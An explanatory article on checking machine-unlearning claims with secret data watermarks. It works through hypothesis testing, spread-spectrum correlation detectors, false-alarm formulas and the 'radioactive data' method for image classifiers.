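# Watermark detection as a test of machine unlearning

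## Deletion requests, machine unlearning and hypothesis tests

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. People request it to protect their privacy or copyright, and companies sometimes want it to remove the effects of mislabelled or poisoned data. The person who requests it usually cannot see whether it happened, because the model runs on someone else's servers. One way to check is to hide a faint secret signal, a kind of watermark, in the data before anyone trains on it, and then use a statistical test to look for that signal in the model after the deletion.

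Suppose a photographer alters the pixel values of 5,000 pictures before putting them online, with changes too small to notice. A secret random number, the *key*, determines the pattern of changes, the *mark*. (A novelist could mark stories similarly by inserting random character sequences.) A company copies the pictures and trains an image classifier on them and a million others. A year later, the photographer asks the company to delete the pictures, and the company says they are gone. An auditor uses the key to run a detector on the company's current model and finds no mark. This result does not by itself show that the pictures no longer influence the model.

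### Why erasing the files leaves the model as it was

Training uses data to set a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Each training step measures how wrong the model is on a few examples and adjusts the weights to make it less wrong. Once training ends, the model no longer needs the examples, so deleting the pictures from every disk the company owns does not change the weights. Gulati and Wunder (2026) note in *Deletion You Can Check* that deleting a record prevents its future use but does not establish whether an existing model still reflects it.

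*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) uses a model simple enough to work out by hand, the average of a list of numbers. Suppose ten numbers average 6 and one of them is 15. Erasing the 15 from the disk leaves the stored average at 6. To remove it from the average as well, someone has to subtract it from the total and divide by nine. This gives (60 − 15)/9 = 5, exactly the average of the other nine numbers. An example can't be subtracted from a neural network this way, because each training update depended on weights that all the earlier examples had already shaped, and nobody can identify the part of a weight that came from one picture.

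Training data sometimes leaves an obvious trace in a model. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely 14 language models were to continue passages from 200 books word for word. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that nearly all of it could be extracted by prompting the model with the book's first few words. Deleting the text file would not have removed the copy in the model. Most training data leaves no trace this easy to recognise, which is a good reason to plant a watermark that one knows how to detect.

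### What complete deletion would be

The *forget set* is the training data that the company has to delete, here the 5,000 marked pictures. The *retain set* is the training data that stays. The usual standard for complete deletion is the *retrained model*, which the company trains from scratch on the retain set alone, using the same procedure. The forget set cannot have affected this model's weights because it was never used to train them.

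*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) puts "gold standard", the common name for retraining without the deleted data, in quotation marks because a retrained model can still produce outputs that resemble that data. For instance, it may generate a deleted phone number because it learned from the remaining ones what phone numbers look like. Retraining removes the data's effect on the model but doesn't guarantee that outputs won't resemble the data. A random mark avoids much of this ambiguity because the remaining data contain nothing from which a retrained model could learn the photographer's key.

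Retraining is also expensive. Sekhari and colleagues write that retraining one modern model can take weeks of computation and cost millions, and a provider may receive many deletion requests. There are two ways to reduce this cost.

*Exact unlearning* produces the same result as retraining without the forget set, but with less computation. Training involves chance (random starting weights, shuffled data), so two retraining runs give different models, and "the same" has to mean the same probabilities over possible models. In a design called SISA, the provider splits the training data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each shard and combines the sub-models. If the forget set lies within one shard, only that shard's sub-model needs retraining. The provider must plan for this before training, though. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can convert an existing model such as Llama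 3 405B.

*Approximate unlearning* changes the already trained model so that it resembles the retrained one, at lower cost than retraining. A crude version pushes the weights in the direction that increases the model's error on the forget set (gradient ascent) while ordinary training continues on the retain set. Many such methods come with no proof of how close they get. For those that do, researchers borrow a definition from differential privacy, the theory of how much one person's data can change a published result. A method satisfies *(ε, δ)-unlearning* if, for every forget set and every set S of possible models,

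Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

Here U is the unlearned model, R is the retrained model, and Pr is the probability over the randomness of training and unlearning. ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities can differ as a ratio, with e ≈ 2.718, and δ (delta) is a small additional allowance. Let S be the set of models that give one of the photographer's pictures its correct label with more than 99% confidence, and suppose retraining produces such a model 5% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, unlearning may produce one at most about 6.5% of the time (1.105 × 5% + 1%). Smaller values of ε and δ mean a closer match. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes that the definition becomes exact unlearning when both are zero.

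The details of the definition vary between papers. For example, Sekhari and colleagues limit the size of the forget set and run the unlearning algorithm on both sides of the comparison, with an empty deletion request on the retrained side. In every version, the guarantee applies to the method over all its possible runs, and it limits what any test, including a watermark detector, can detect. Proofs are scarce for deep neural networks, where people most want them. According to Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, most of the proven methods need a convex loss, meaning roughly that the error surface is a single bowl with no separate valleys. Deep neural networks do not have a convex loss, and only a handful of recent methods work without one.

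### Three parties, and what each can see

The *data owner* is the party whose data went into training, the *provider* trains and runs the model, and the *auditor* tests whether deletion happened. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning verification, uses almost the same three roles and notes that the owner may also act as the auditor.

The owner, the provider and the auditor have very unequal access to information. The owner has the original pictures, the marked copies and the key. The provider has the training data, the weights from before and after the deletion, and the training records. The auditor has whatever the others hand over. The provider may also have reasons to cheat. In *Machine Unlearning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) list saving resources, an interest in sensitive data and fear that the model will get worse. They add that the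 owner should keep the marking hidden from the provider, who could otherwise interfere with the check.

An auditor with *black-box access* can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs, while one with *white-box access* can also inspect the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) also includes gradients (the directions in which the weights would move to reduce an error) and permission to train the model further in white-box access, and describes intermediate levels, such as seeing output probabilities. Gulati and Wunder add a level that matters for deletion in particular, where the auditor has the model from both before and after the request and can measure what changed.

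*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that white-box access typically does not extend to the training data. An auditor may therefore read every weight and still not know what went into the last training run. Black-box access has a further weakness, because a provider can block certain outputs with a filter and leave the weights unchanged. Bogen and colleagues class this as suppression, as opposed to removal, but the two can look alike to an auditor who sees only the outputs.

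Marks are one of several types of verification method. Xue and colleagues call them active fingerprints and group them with backdoors, which are planted triggers that make a model give a chosen wrong answer. Most of these methods need only black-box access and few resources to run, but someone has to prepare the data before training. Membership inference needs no such preparation. It tests whether the model responds to a record as it would to training data, for instance with unusually high confidence. Performance checks compare the unlearned model's behaviour on the forget set with that of the original or a retrained model, or count how many rounds of training it takes to relearn the deleted data. Some unlearning algorithms come with an (ε, δ) proof, which an auditor with white-box access can check against the parameters. A provider can also log every training step so that an auditor can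 replay the log and confirm that no step used the forget set. Such logs can be forged by swapping data points, and the cryptographic or hardware protections against forgery require substantial resources.

These families do not always give the same result. Xue and colleagues cite work in which a model met one criterion for successful unlearning and failed another. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) argues that the standard scores for forgetting, performance on the retained data and resistance to membership inference do not directly give the user verifiable evidence of deletion.

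### How a test decides

A mark test is a hypothesis test, whose parts can be illustrated with a coin. Suppose someone suspects that a coin favours heads. The *null hypothesis* is the default explanation, that the coin is fair. The *alternative hypothesis* is that it favours heads. The tester decides to toss the coin 20 times and use the number of heads as the *test statistic*. The tester also sets a *threshold* in advance, and will call the coin biased if there are 15 or more heads.

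A fair coin gives 15 or more heads in 20 tosses about 2.1% of the time. This is the *false-positive rate*, written α, which is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. The tester can calculate it without knowing how a biased coin would behave. If the coin lands heads 16 times, the tester can also report a *p-value*, the probability that a fair coin would give at least that many heads, which is about 0.6%. The p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair, which would depend on how common biased coins are.

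Suppose the coin is biased and lands heads 70% of the time. It reaches 15 heads in only about 42% of such experiments. So the *power* of the test, its probability of detecting this coin's bias, is 42%, and the *missed-detection rate* is the remaining 58%. For a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, the power falls to about 6%. The false-positive rate is 2.1% in both cases. With 100 tosses and a threshold of 61 heads, the false-positive rate is about 1.8% and the power rises to about 98% for the 70% coin, but it is still poor for the 55% coin.

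In a mark test, the usual null hypothesis is "the model did not learn from the marked data". The test statistic measures how well the model's behaviour or weights match the owner's key, and α is the probability that the detector reports a mark when the null hypothesis is true. Because the key is random, the auditor knows how the statistic behaves under the null hypothesis: the owner's key is one draw among many possible keys and should not stand out. An auditor can score the model against the real key and 999 keys that nobody used. If the null hypothesis is true, the real key will rank in the top ten 1% of the time. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) describes a ranking test of this kind. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, also get a guaranteed false detection rate from a randomly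 sampled text mark, with only black-box access to the model.

When the test follows a deletion request, a model retrained without the marked data satisfies the null hypothesis exactly. An approximately unlearned model did once learn from that data, so it is more useful to measure how much of the mark's original signal it still shows, called its *residual mark strength*. Xue and colleagues accordingly rate all fingerprint methods as having no formal guarantee about forgetting. This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' guarantee, which concerns false alarms.

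Sarmasarkar and colleagues built an audit on the same one-sided logic, with the null hypothesis that ε lies below a given value. Their auditor trains and unlearns repeatedly, each time choosing at random which batches of data go into the forget set and which stay out of training altogether, and then guesses from the unlearned model which were which. If it guesses right too often, it rejects the null hypothesis. For methods without a proof, the audit often put ε above 50, where e^ε is around 5 × 10²¹ and the definition provides no useful guarantee. For methods with a proof, it found only very small lower bounds, which Sarmasarkar and colleagues say "do not falsify" the guarantees. This careful wording is necessary because failing to reject a null hypothesis does not prove it.

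In the photographer's case, a false positive would lead the auditor to accuse a company whose model never learned from the pictures. The auditor can hold that risk to 1% or less by choosing the threshold. A false negative would lead the auditor to clear a company whose model still carries the pictures' influence. Its probability depends on the strength of the remaining signal, which the auditor does not choose. What does a negative result from a detector with a 1% false-positive rate establish about a deletion? What more would an auditor need before signing a *certificate of deletion*, a statement, with a bounded probability of being wrong, that no more than a stated amount of the forget set's influence remains?

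## How a spread-spectrum watermark detector controls false alarms

Engineers developed watermark detectors with a controlled false-positive rate in the 1990s, before machine unlearning, to recognise copies of pictures, music and films. *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia* (Cox, Kilian and colleagues, 1997) described the best-known method. These detectors tested files, but much of the method's arithmetic carries over to tests on models. Watermarking engineers call the false-positive rate the *false-alarm rate*, and the symbol α stands for both.

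### Adding a weak pattern to many numbers

A digital picture or recording is a list of numbers, called *coefficients* below. They may be pixel values or the strengths of the different frequencies in the picture or sound. Cox and colleagues argued that a mark must be in the components that matter most to the eye or ear if it is to survive common distortions. A large change to those components would spoil the picture or sound, so their method borrows an idea from spread-spectrum radio. A radio transmitter spreads a message over a wide band of frequencies, with very little of it at any one frequency, and a receiver that knows the spreading pattern can add the pieces up again.

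To mark a file in this way, the owner feeds the key into a pseudo-random generator, which produces a list of n numbers w₁, …, wₙ, each +1 or −1. The owner then changes every coefficient slightly:

yᵢ = xᵢ + a·wᵢ

Here xᵢ is the original coefficient, yᵢ is the marked one, and a is the *amplitude* of the mark. With a = 0.5 and the pattern +1, −1, −1, +1, the coefficients 12, −7, 3, −15 become 12.5, −7.5, 2.5, −14.5.

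Published schemes differ in their details. *Optimal Watermark Embedding and Detection Strategies Under Limited Detection Resources* (Merhav and Sabbag, 2007) also describes a multiplicative version, in which larger coefficients receive larger changes. *Spread-Spectrum Watermarking of Audio Signals* (Kirovski and Malvar, 2003) describes marking audio by changing the strengths of frequencies between 200 Hz and 2 kHz, typically by 0.5 to 2.5 decibels. At an amplitude in that range, trained listeners could not tell the marked clips from the originals.

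### The correlation detector

To look for the mark, the detector multiplies each coefficient of the file by the matching element of the pattern and averages the products:

T = (1/n) Σ yᵢwᵢ

For the four unmarked coefficients above, T = (12 + 7 − 3 − 15)/4 = 0.25. For the marked ones it is 0.75. The difference is exactly the amplitude, and the algebra shows why:

T = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ + a·wᵢ)wᵢ = (1/n) Σ xᵢwᵢ + a

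The last step uses wᵢ² = 1, so every element of the mark contributes +a, whatever its sign, and these contributions add up. The file's own coefficients are unrelated to the pattern, so their products with it are positive about as often as negative and mostly cancel, leaving some noise. With only four coefficients, this noise can easily exceed 0.5, which makes the detector useless on such a short file.

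The size of the noise depends on n. Suppose that the original coefficients are independent and follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Multiplying by +1 or −1 does not change their spread, so each product xᵢwᵢ has variance σ². The sum of n products has variance nσ², and dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The test statistic therefore has these distributions:

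- without the mark, T is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ/√n;
- with the mark, T is Gaussian with mean a and standard deviation σ/√n.

Correlation may look like an arbitrary way to combine the numbers, but Merhav and Sabbag point out that it is the optimal test for this model. The reason is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics. Among all tests with the same α, the most powerful one computes how much more probable the data are under the alternative hypothesis than under the null hypothesis, and compares this ratio with a threshold. For Gaussian coefficients the logarithm of the ratio works out as

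(n·a/σ²)·(T − a/2)

The likelihood ratio depends on the file only through T and increases with T. Setting a threshold on T is therefore equivalent to setting one on the ratio, and no other test with the same false-alarm rate α detects this mark more often.

### Setting the threshold

The detector reports a mark when T reaches a threshold t. To choose t, the auditor needs only the distribution of T without the mark:

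t = z_α · σ/√n

Here z_α is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability α. For α = 1% it is 2.326, and for α = 10⁻⁶ it is 4.753. The amplitude a does not appear in this formula, so the auditor can fix the false-alarm rate without knowing how strong the effect is, as with the coin.

The power does depend on the amplitude:

power = Φ(a√n/σ − z_α)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The term a√n/σ is the distance between the two bell curves, measured in standard deviations.

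In a file with n = 10,000 coefficients of standard deviation σ = 10, a mark of amplitude a = 0.5 changes each coefficient by only a twentieth of a standard deviation. But T has a standard deviation of 10/√10,000 = 0.1, so its mean of 0.5 in a marked file is 5 standard deviations above zero. At α = 10⁻⁶ the threshold is about 0.475, which is about a quarter of a standard deviation below that mean, so the detector finds the mark in about 60% of marked files (its power).

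A looser threshold finds more marks and raises more false alarms. For the same file and the same mark:

| False-alarm rate α | Threshold t | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.233 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.309 | 97.2% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.475 | 60% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.600 | 16% |

Which row to use is a practical choice that the mathematics doesn't settle. The usual approach in watermarking is to cap the false-alarm rate and then minimise the missed-detection rate, as Merhav and Sabbag do. The cap is strict because a detector may scan millions of unmarked files, and at α = 1% it would flag 10,000 out of every million. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, use a rate of one in a million. They see little practical value in a rate as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰ if the mark then survives only a few kinds of image processing, and prefer a modest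 rate at which the mark survives many.

Some missed detections are avoidable. A marked file falls short of the threshold when its own coefficients happen to correlate negatively with the pattern, and the owner, who has the original, can check for this before publishing. Merhav and Sabbag prove that adapting the change to the file, instead of just adding a·w, makes the missed-detection rate fall exponentially faster as n grows.

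### Why more coefficients help so much

The distance between the two bell curves is a√n/σ standard deviations, because averaging over more coefficients leaves the mark's contribution at a and shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√n. With 2,500 coefficients instead of 10,000, the distance falls from 5 standard deviations to 2.5, and the power at α = 10⁻⁶ falls from 60% to about 1.2%. With 40,000 coefficients, the distance is 10 standard deviations, the threshold drops to about 0.238, and the detector misses fewer than one marked file in 10 million. Quadrupling the number of coefficients increases the distance as much as doubling the amplitude does, without making the mark more visible.

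Su and Girod (2000), in *Fundamental Performance Limits of Power-Spectrum Condition-Compliant Watermarks*, describe how to turn this into a design rule: fix the false-alarm rate, solve for the threshold, put the threshold into the formula for missed detections, and solve for n. In the present notation, with β for the missed-detection rate and z_β defined like z_α,

n = ((z_α + z_β)·σ/a)²

The running example needs about 20,000 coefficients to reach a power of 99% at α = 10⁻⁶. Su and Girod note that a picture has a fixed number of pixels, whereas a recording or film may have as many samples as the owner wants.

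Reducing the noise σ helps for the same reason. Kirovski and Malvar filter out the large, slow variations in an audio spectrum before correlating. This typically cuts the signal's variance to just over a quarter and leaves the mark nearly intact, so a detector without the filter would need almost four times as much audio. A detector that has the original file can go further and subtract it, which removes most of the noise. Su and Girod calculated the benefit for a mark with a thousandth of the file's power, after someone had filtered the file and added noise. For an average error rate of one in a million, a detector with the original needed 10,000 samples, while a *blind* detector, which has only the key and the suspect file, needed 100,000.

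### Normalized correlation and the cone

The threshold of 0.475 is right only if σ really is 10. If someone doubles the contrast of an unmarked picture, its coefficients have a standard deviation of 20 and T has a standard deviation of 0.2. An unmarked file then passes the same threshold about 0.9% of the time, almost 9,000 times as often as intended. *Normalized correlation* avoids this by dividing by the lengths of the two lists:

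c = Σ yᵢwᵢ / (‖y‖·‖w‖), where ‖y‖ = √(Σ yᵢ²)

Doubling every coefficient doubles the top and the bottom of the fraction, so c stays the same. y and w are arrows in a space with one dimension per coefficient, and c is the cosine of the angle between them. c is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The detector reports a mark when c is at least some threshold τ, that is, when y lies within a certain angle of w. The points where this happens form a cone with its tip at the origin and w as its axis.

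If the coefficients of an unmarked file are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and equal variance, the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. *Asymptotically Optimum Universal One-Bit Watermarking for Gaussian Covertexts and Gaussian Attacks* (2008) puts it as "there are no preferred directions". The false-alarm rate α is therefore the fraction of the sphere's surface that lies inside the cone, and it doesn't depend on the standard deviation σ.

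In three dimensions the fraction is (1 − τ)/2, so a cone with τ = 0.5, which reaches 60° from its axis, covers a quarter of the sphere. The same cone covers about 1% of the sphere in 20 dimensions and about 5 parts in 100 million in 100 dimensions. In high dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, so even a modest correlation with the key is very unlikely to arise by chance.

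For d dimensions and τ between 0 and 1, the formula is

P(c ≥ τ) = ½ [1 − I_{τ²}(½, (d−1)/2)]

where I is the regularized incomplete beta function, which standard statistical software can compute. I_x(p, q) is the probability that a random number from the beta distribution with parameters p and q is at most x. *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces* (2021) starts its derivation from a simple recipe for a random direction: draw d independent standard Gaussian numbers G₁, …, G_d and divide the list by its length. Rotating the space changes no angles, so the key may as well point along the first axis. The cosine is then

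c = G₁ / √(G₁² + … + G_d²)

and c² is the share that one squared Gaussian number contributes to the sum of d of them. This share follows a beta distribution with parameters ½ and (d−1)/2, so the probability that c² is at least τ² is 1 − I_{τ²}(½, (d−1)/2). That event includes correlations of −τ and below as well as those of τ and above. The two are equally likely, which is where the factor ½ comes from.

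The factor of ½ is easy to leave out by mistake. The 2021 derivation and the detector of Gesny and Giboulot both use the absolute value of the correlation, so their detection region is a double cone around w and −w, and their formula correctly has no ½. But a mark that the owner added with a positive sign should only raise the correlation, so a single cone is the natural choice here. *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026) uses a single cone and gives a threshold of about 0.148 for 1,024 dimensions and α = 10⁻⁶. With a double cone, the same threshold would give a false-alarm rate of two in a million.

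Before this formula was in use, Matt Miller and Jeffrey Bloom had shown how to compute the same probability exactly, as a ratio of two integrals:

P(c ≥ τ) = ∫₀^{arccos τ} sin^{d−2}φ dφ / ∫₀^{π} sin^{d−2}φ dφ

The top integral adds up thin rings of the sphere from the axis to the edge of the cone, and the bottom one adds up the rings of the whole sphere. Their ratio depends only on the threshold and the number of dimensions. Furon, Jégourel and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating the Probability of False Alarm for a Zero-Bit Watermarking Technique*, found it strange that nobody had noticed the beta-function form, which gives the ratio without numerical integration.

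Exactness makes a practical difference. Merhav and Sabbag also give a simpler rule, meant for large n, which keeps the false-alarm rate at about e^(−λn) or less by setting τ = √(1 − e^(−2λ)). In the running example, with n = d = 10,000 and α = 10⁻⁶, this gives τ ≈ 0.0525, whereas the exact threshold is 0.0475. A marked file has an average correlation of about 0.05, between the two. The simple rule is safe, but it lowers the power from about 60% to about 40%. (The exact cone reaches 87.3° from its axis and so takes in nearly half of all *angles*, but only a millionth of the sphere.)

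Real pictures have preferred directions, since neighbouring pixels resemble each other and some frequencies are much stronger than others. Developers therefore transform the coefficients before applying the formula, then check the result on unmarked images. Gesny and Giboulot rescaled the outputs of two neural-network detectors so that they varied equally in all directions. *Beyond Bit Matching* compared unmarked images with random keys. The formula fitted the paper's own system, VectorMark, but not a rival, SS-FM, whose outputs for unmarked images averaged well away from zero, so the developers had to estimate its threshold from those images instead.

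### The trouble with checking one in a million

An auditor can also estimate the false-alarm rate without theory, by running the detector on a large collection of unmarked files and counting the false alarms. This works well at α = 1%. At α = 10⁻⁶, a million files should produce one false alarm on average, which is too few to estimate the true rate accurately. If the count is zero, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three in a million. Furon and colleagues show that with N files, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(αN), so measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10% requires about 100 million files. They complain that developers who advertise very low false-alarm rates have usually measured them very inaccurately.

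Replacing the count with a bell curve is unsafe. T is an average of many products, so by the central limit theorem the bulk of its distribution is close to Gaussian even when the coefficients are not. A threshold for α = 10⁻⁶ is far out in the tail, where Furon and colleagues call the approximation "very bad". For example, a fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row with a probability of about 0.95 in a million, while a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the number of heads gives 3.9 in a million. An overestimate like this is cautious. But if the coefficients include occasional very large values, as those of photographs do, the approximation can underestimate the probability, and the detector then raises more false alarms than its stated α.

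Furon and colleagues found a cheaper way to estimate rare events. Their algorithm breaks one very unlikely event into a chain of likely ones:

1. Generate several thousand random unmarked vectors and compute their scores.
2. Set a provisional threshold that, say, three quarters of them pass.
3. Discard the rest, and replace them with slightly altered copies of the vectors that passed, keeping only alterations that still pass.
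4. Repeat with a higher provisional threshold until it reaches the real one.

If each round keeps three quarters of the vectors, the probability of passing after k rounds is about (¾)^k. One test used both halves of a double cone in 20 dimensions with τ = 0.95, because the formula gives the true probability for that shape, 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹. All 1,000 runs with 12,800 vectors gave estimates between 4.0 and 5.7 × 10⁻¹¹, and each run took about a million score computations. Simple counting would have needed more than 2 trillion. The algorithm generates its vectors from a statistical model of unmarked files, so it estimates the false-alarm rate under that model and cannot show whether real files behave differently.

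Using a random key can avoid this problem. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) distinguishes two definitions of the false-alarm rate. In the first, the key is fixed and the unmarked image is random, so the rate depends on the distribution of images. In the second, the image is fixed and the key is random. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) proves the double-cone formula for the second definition, with a key that is equally likely to point in any direction. The formula then holds for any image that does not depend on the key. It is only approximate for a key made of +1s and −1s, which can point in only 2ⁿ directions, but it is exact for a key drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

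### From a marked file to a trained model

The detector described so far works on a copy of the marked file, perhaps a degraded one. After a deletion request, the auditor has to test the model instead, and no weight in it corresponds to a particular pixel. The mark can affect the weights only through training, which uses the 5,000 marked pictures together with a million others. For a correlation test to work, the auditor has to compute a list of numbers from the model's weights or outputs, and the owner has to design the mark so that training on it shifts those numbers in a direction set by the key.

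The detector still controls false alarms when it tests a model instead of a picture. An auditor usually has one model to test and cannot describe a "typical" unmarked model the way engineers describe typical unmarked pictures. Defining the false-alarm rate over random keys, with the model held fixed, removes the need for that description. If the key is uniformly random, the random-direction formula gives a rate of α for a model that never learned from the marked pictures.

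Power is harder to carry over from files to models. The owner sets the amplitude in a file, here to 0.5, but the amplitude in a model is whatever training leaves, which may depend on the learning algorithm, the share of marked pictures and the length of training. The number of coefficients is now the length of the list that the auditor computes from the model, which may be much smaller than the number of pixels. Subtracting the original would help here too, but for a model the equivalent of the unmarked original is the retrained model, which a provider using approximate unlearning has avoided making. If the list has 10,000 entries with a standard deviation of 10, and training passes on half of an amplitude of 0.5, the distance between the two bell curves falls to 2.5 standard deviations. At α = 10⁻⁶, the detector would then find the mark in about one of every 80 tests, even though the model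 learned from all the pictures.

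## Marking images so that a trained classifier carries the mark

*Radioactive Data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) applies a correlation test to the weights in the last layer of an image classifier. The name refers to the radioactive markers that doctors use to follow a substance through the body. The test closely resembles the normalized-correlation detector, with the model's weights in place of a picture's coefficients, and it controls false alarms in the same way.

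### Why an ordinary watermark leaves little trace

A spread-spectrum watermark looks much the same on a picture of a cat as on a picture of a bus, so it doesn't help a classifier tell them apart. Sablayrolles and colleagues argue that training ignores such patterns, though their own experiment suggests it doesn't ignore them completely. When every picture in the training set carried an ordinary watermark, they could detect it in the trained classifier with a p-value of about 0.001. But a photographer whose pictures make up one in 200 of the training set would be unlikely to detect the mark, because the trace is faint even when every picture carries it.

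The marked images in each class share a hidden pattern, with one pattern for cats, for example, and another for buses. This makes the pattern weak evidence of the class, so the classifier learns it during training, as it learns features like whiskers or wheels.

### How the owner marks the pictures

An image classifier works in two stages. A *feature extractor*, written φ, turns a picture x into a list of d numbers, its *features*. For ResNet-18, a small standard network, d is 512. The last layer has one weight vector wᵢ for each class i. It computes the class's score, wᵢ·φ(x), by multiplying wᵢ and φ(x) element by element and adding the products. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

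The owner's key is a set of random directions u₁, u₂, …, one per class, each a d-dimensional vector of length 1. Suppose the owner could change features directly, and added a·uᵢ to the features of every marked picture in class i. Training builds up wᵢ largely by adding multiples of the features of that class's pictures, so each marked picture would also add a little of uᵢ. These contributions all have the same sign, so they accumulate as the mark's contributions do in a correlation detector, and wᵢ ends up pointing slightly more towards uᵢ than chance would explain.

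In practice the owner can change only pixels. Sablayrolles and colleagues therefore take a network that they have already trained, with feature extractor φ₀, and search for an altered version x′ of each picture that minimises

−(φ₀(x′) − φ₀(x))·uᵢ + λ₁‖x′ − x‖ + λ₂‖φ₀(x′) − φ₀(x)‖

The first term rewards a shift of the features along uᵢ. The second penalises changes to the pixels, and the third penalises large changes to the features overall. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. No pixel value may change by more than 10 levels out of 255, and the typical change is about 2. Providers usually train on random crops of each picture, so the search also averages over random crops.

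The labels stay correct, so nobody can find the marked pictures by looking for labelling errors. But because each direction belongs to a class, the owner has to anticipate how the provider will label the pictures.

### How the auditor reads the mark

The provider now trains a network from scratch, with a new feature extractor φₜ. Its features need not correspond to those of the owner's network. Feature 7 of the owner's network may reappear in the new one as feature 300 at three times the scale, or as a mixture of several features. The auditor therefore has to map one set of features to the other before comparing them.

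To do this, the auditor runs both networks on unmarked pictures that neither side used for training, and uses least-squares regression to find the matrix M for which φₜ(x) ≈ Mφ₀(x). The score for class i is then

wᵢ·φₜ(x) ≈ wᵢ·Mφ₀(x) = (Mᵀwᵢ)·φ₀(x)

The vector vᵢ = Mᵀwᵢ is the provider's weight vector for class i, expressed in the features of the owner's network. The auditor computes the cosine cᵢ of the angle between vᵢ and uᵢ.

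If the model never learned from the marked pictures, the cosine follows the single-cone formula because uᵢ is random. The cosine then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.044 for 512 dimensions. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore about 2.3 standard deviations above zero, with a p-value of about 0.012.

The preprint by Sablayrolles and colleagues gives the wrong formula for P(c ≥ τ), I_{τ²}(½, (d−1)/2). This is the probability that the cosine lies between −τ and τ, so it equals 0 at τ = 0, where P(c ≥ τ) should be ½, and 1 at τ = 1, where it should be 0. For a cosine of 0.1, it gives about 0.98. The experiments can't have used this formula, because the reported p-values fall as the share of marked data rises. The conference version corrects the parameters.

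A classifier with 1,000 classes gives 1,000 p-values, and *Fisher's method* combines them. Under the null hypothesis, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The sum over k independent classes,

Z = −2 Σ ln pᵢ

then follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, and the combined p-value is the probability that such a variable is at least as large as Z. Five classes with p = 0.012 each give Z ≈ 44 and a combined p-value of about 3 in a million. Weak evidence adds up here as it does over the coefficients of a picture. A cosine of 0.01 in a single class would mean nothing, but an average of 0.01 over 1,000 classes would be about seven standard deviations above zero.

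Sablayrolles and colleagues ran the test on two ready-made models that had never seen marked data and got unremarkable p-values, 0.15 for a ResNet-18 and 0.51 for a ResNet-50. Two models are far too few to check small p-values, whose guarantee comes from the random key. *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces*, which shares three authors with the radioactive-data paper, checks the double-cone formula on a larger scale, using features of pictures instead of weights of models. With the false-alarm rate set to one in a million, the detector raised one false alarm on the 1,281,167 photographs in ImageNet.

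### How much of the mark survived training

In their main 2020 experiments, Sablayrolles and colleagues also used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They marked between 1% and 20% of the pictures and trained classifiers with ordinary settings. In the easiest case, they kept the owner's feature extractor and trained only the last layer. Marking 1% of the pictures then gave a p-value of 10⁻³⁸ with random crops.

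Training the whole network from scratch was a harder test. The table lists log₁₀ p, so −2 means a p-value of 0.01, and each further decrease of 1 divides the p-value by ten.

| Model tested | 1% marked | 2% marked | 5% marked | 10% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, random crops | −4.85 | −12.63 | −48.8 | below −150 |
| ResNet-18, centre crops (preprint) | −0.66 | −1.64 | −4.60 | −11.37 |
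| ResNet-18, centre crops (conference version) | −1.07 | −2.09 | −8.79 | −26.18 |
| ResNet-50 | −6.9 | −12.3 | −50.22 | −131.09 |
| DenseNet-121 | −5.39 | −11.63 | −41.24 | −138.36 |
| VGG-16 | −2.14 | −4.49 | −13.01 | −33.28 |
| Copy of a ResNet-18, made by distillation | −1.58 | −3.07 | −13.60 | −34.22 |

The owner's network was always a ResNet-18, so the rows for ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 show that the mark carries over to networks with a different design. The ResNet-18 classifiers lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when up to 10% of the data was marked.

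The results that matter most to an auditor judging a deletion are those for centre crops, where the network sees only the central part of each picture. With 1% of the data marked, the preprint reports log₁₀ p = −0.66, a p-value of about 0.22, and the conference version reports −1.07, or about 0.085. Neither meets a 5% threshold, although the models had been trained on about 12,800 marked pictures and nothing had been deleted. If the owner had asked for deletion and the provider had done nothing, the auditor would have found no mark and might have concluded that the deletion had worked.

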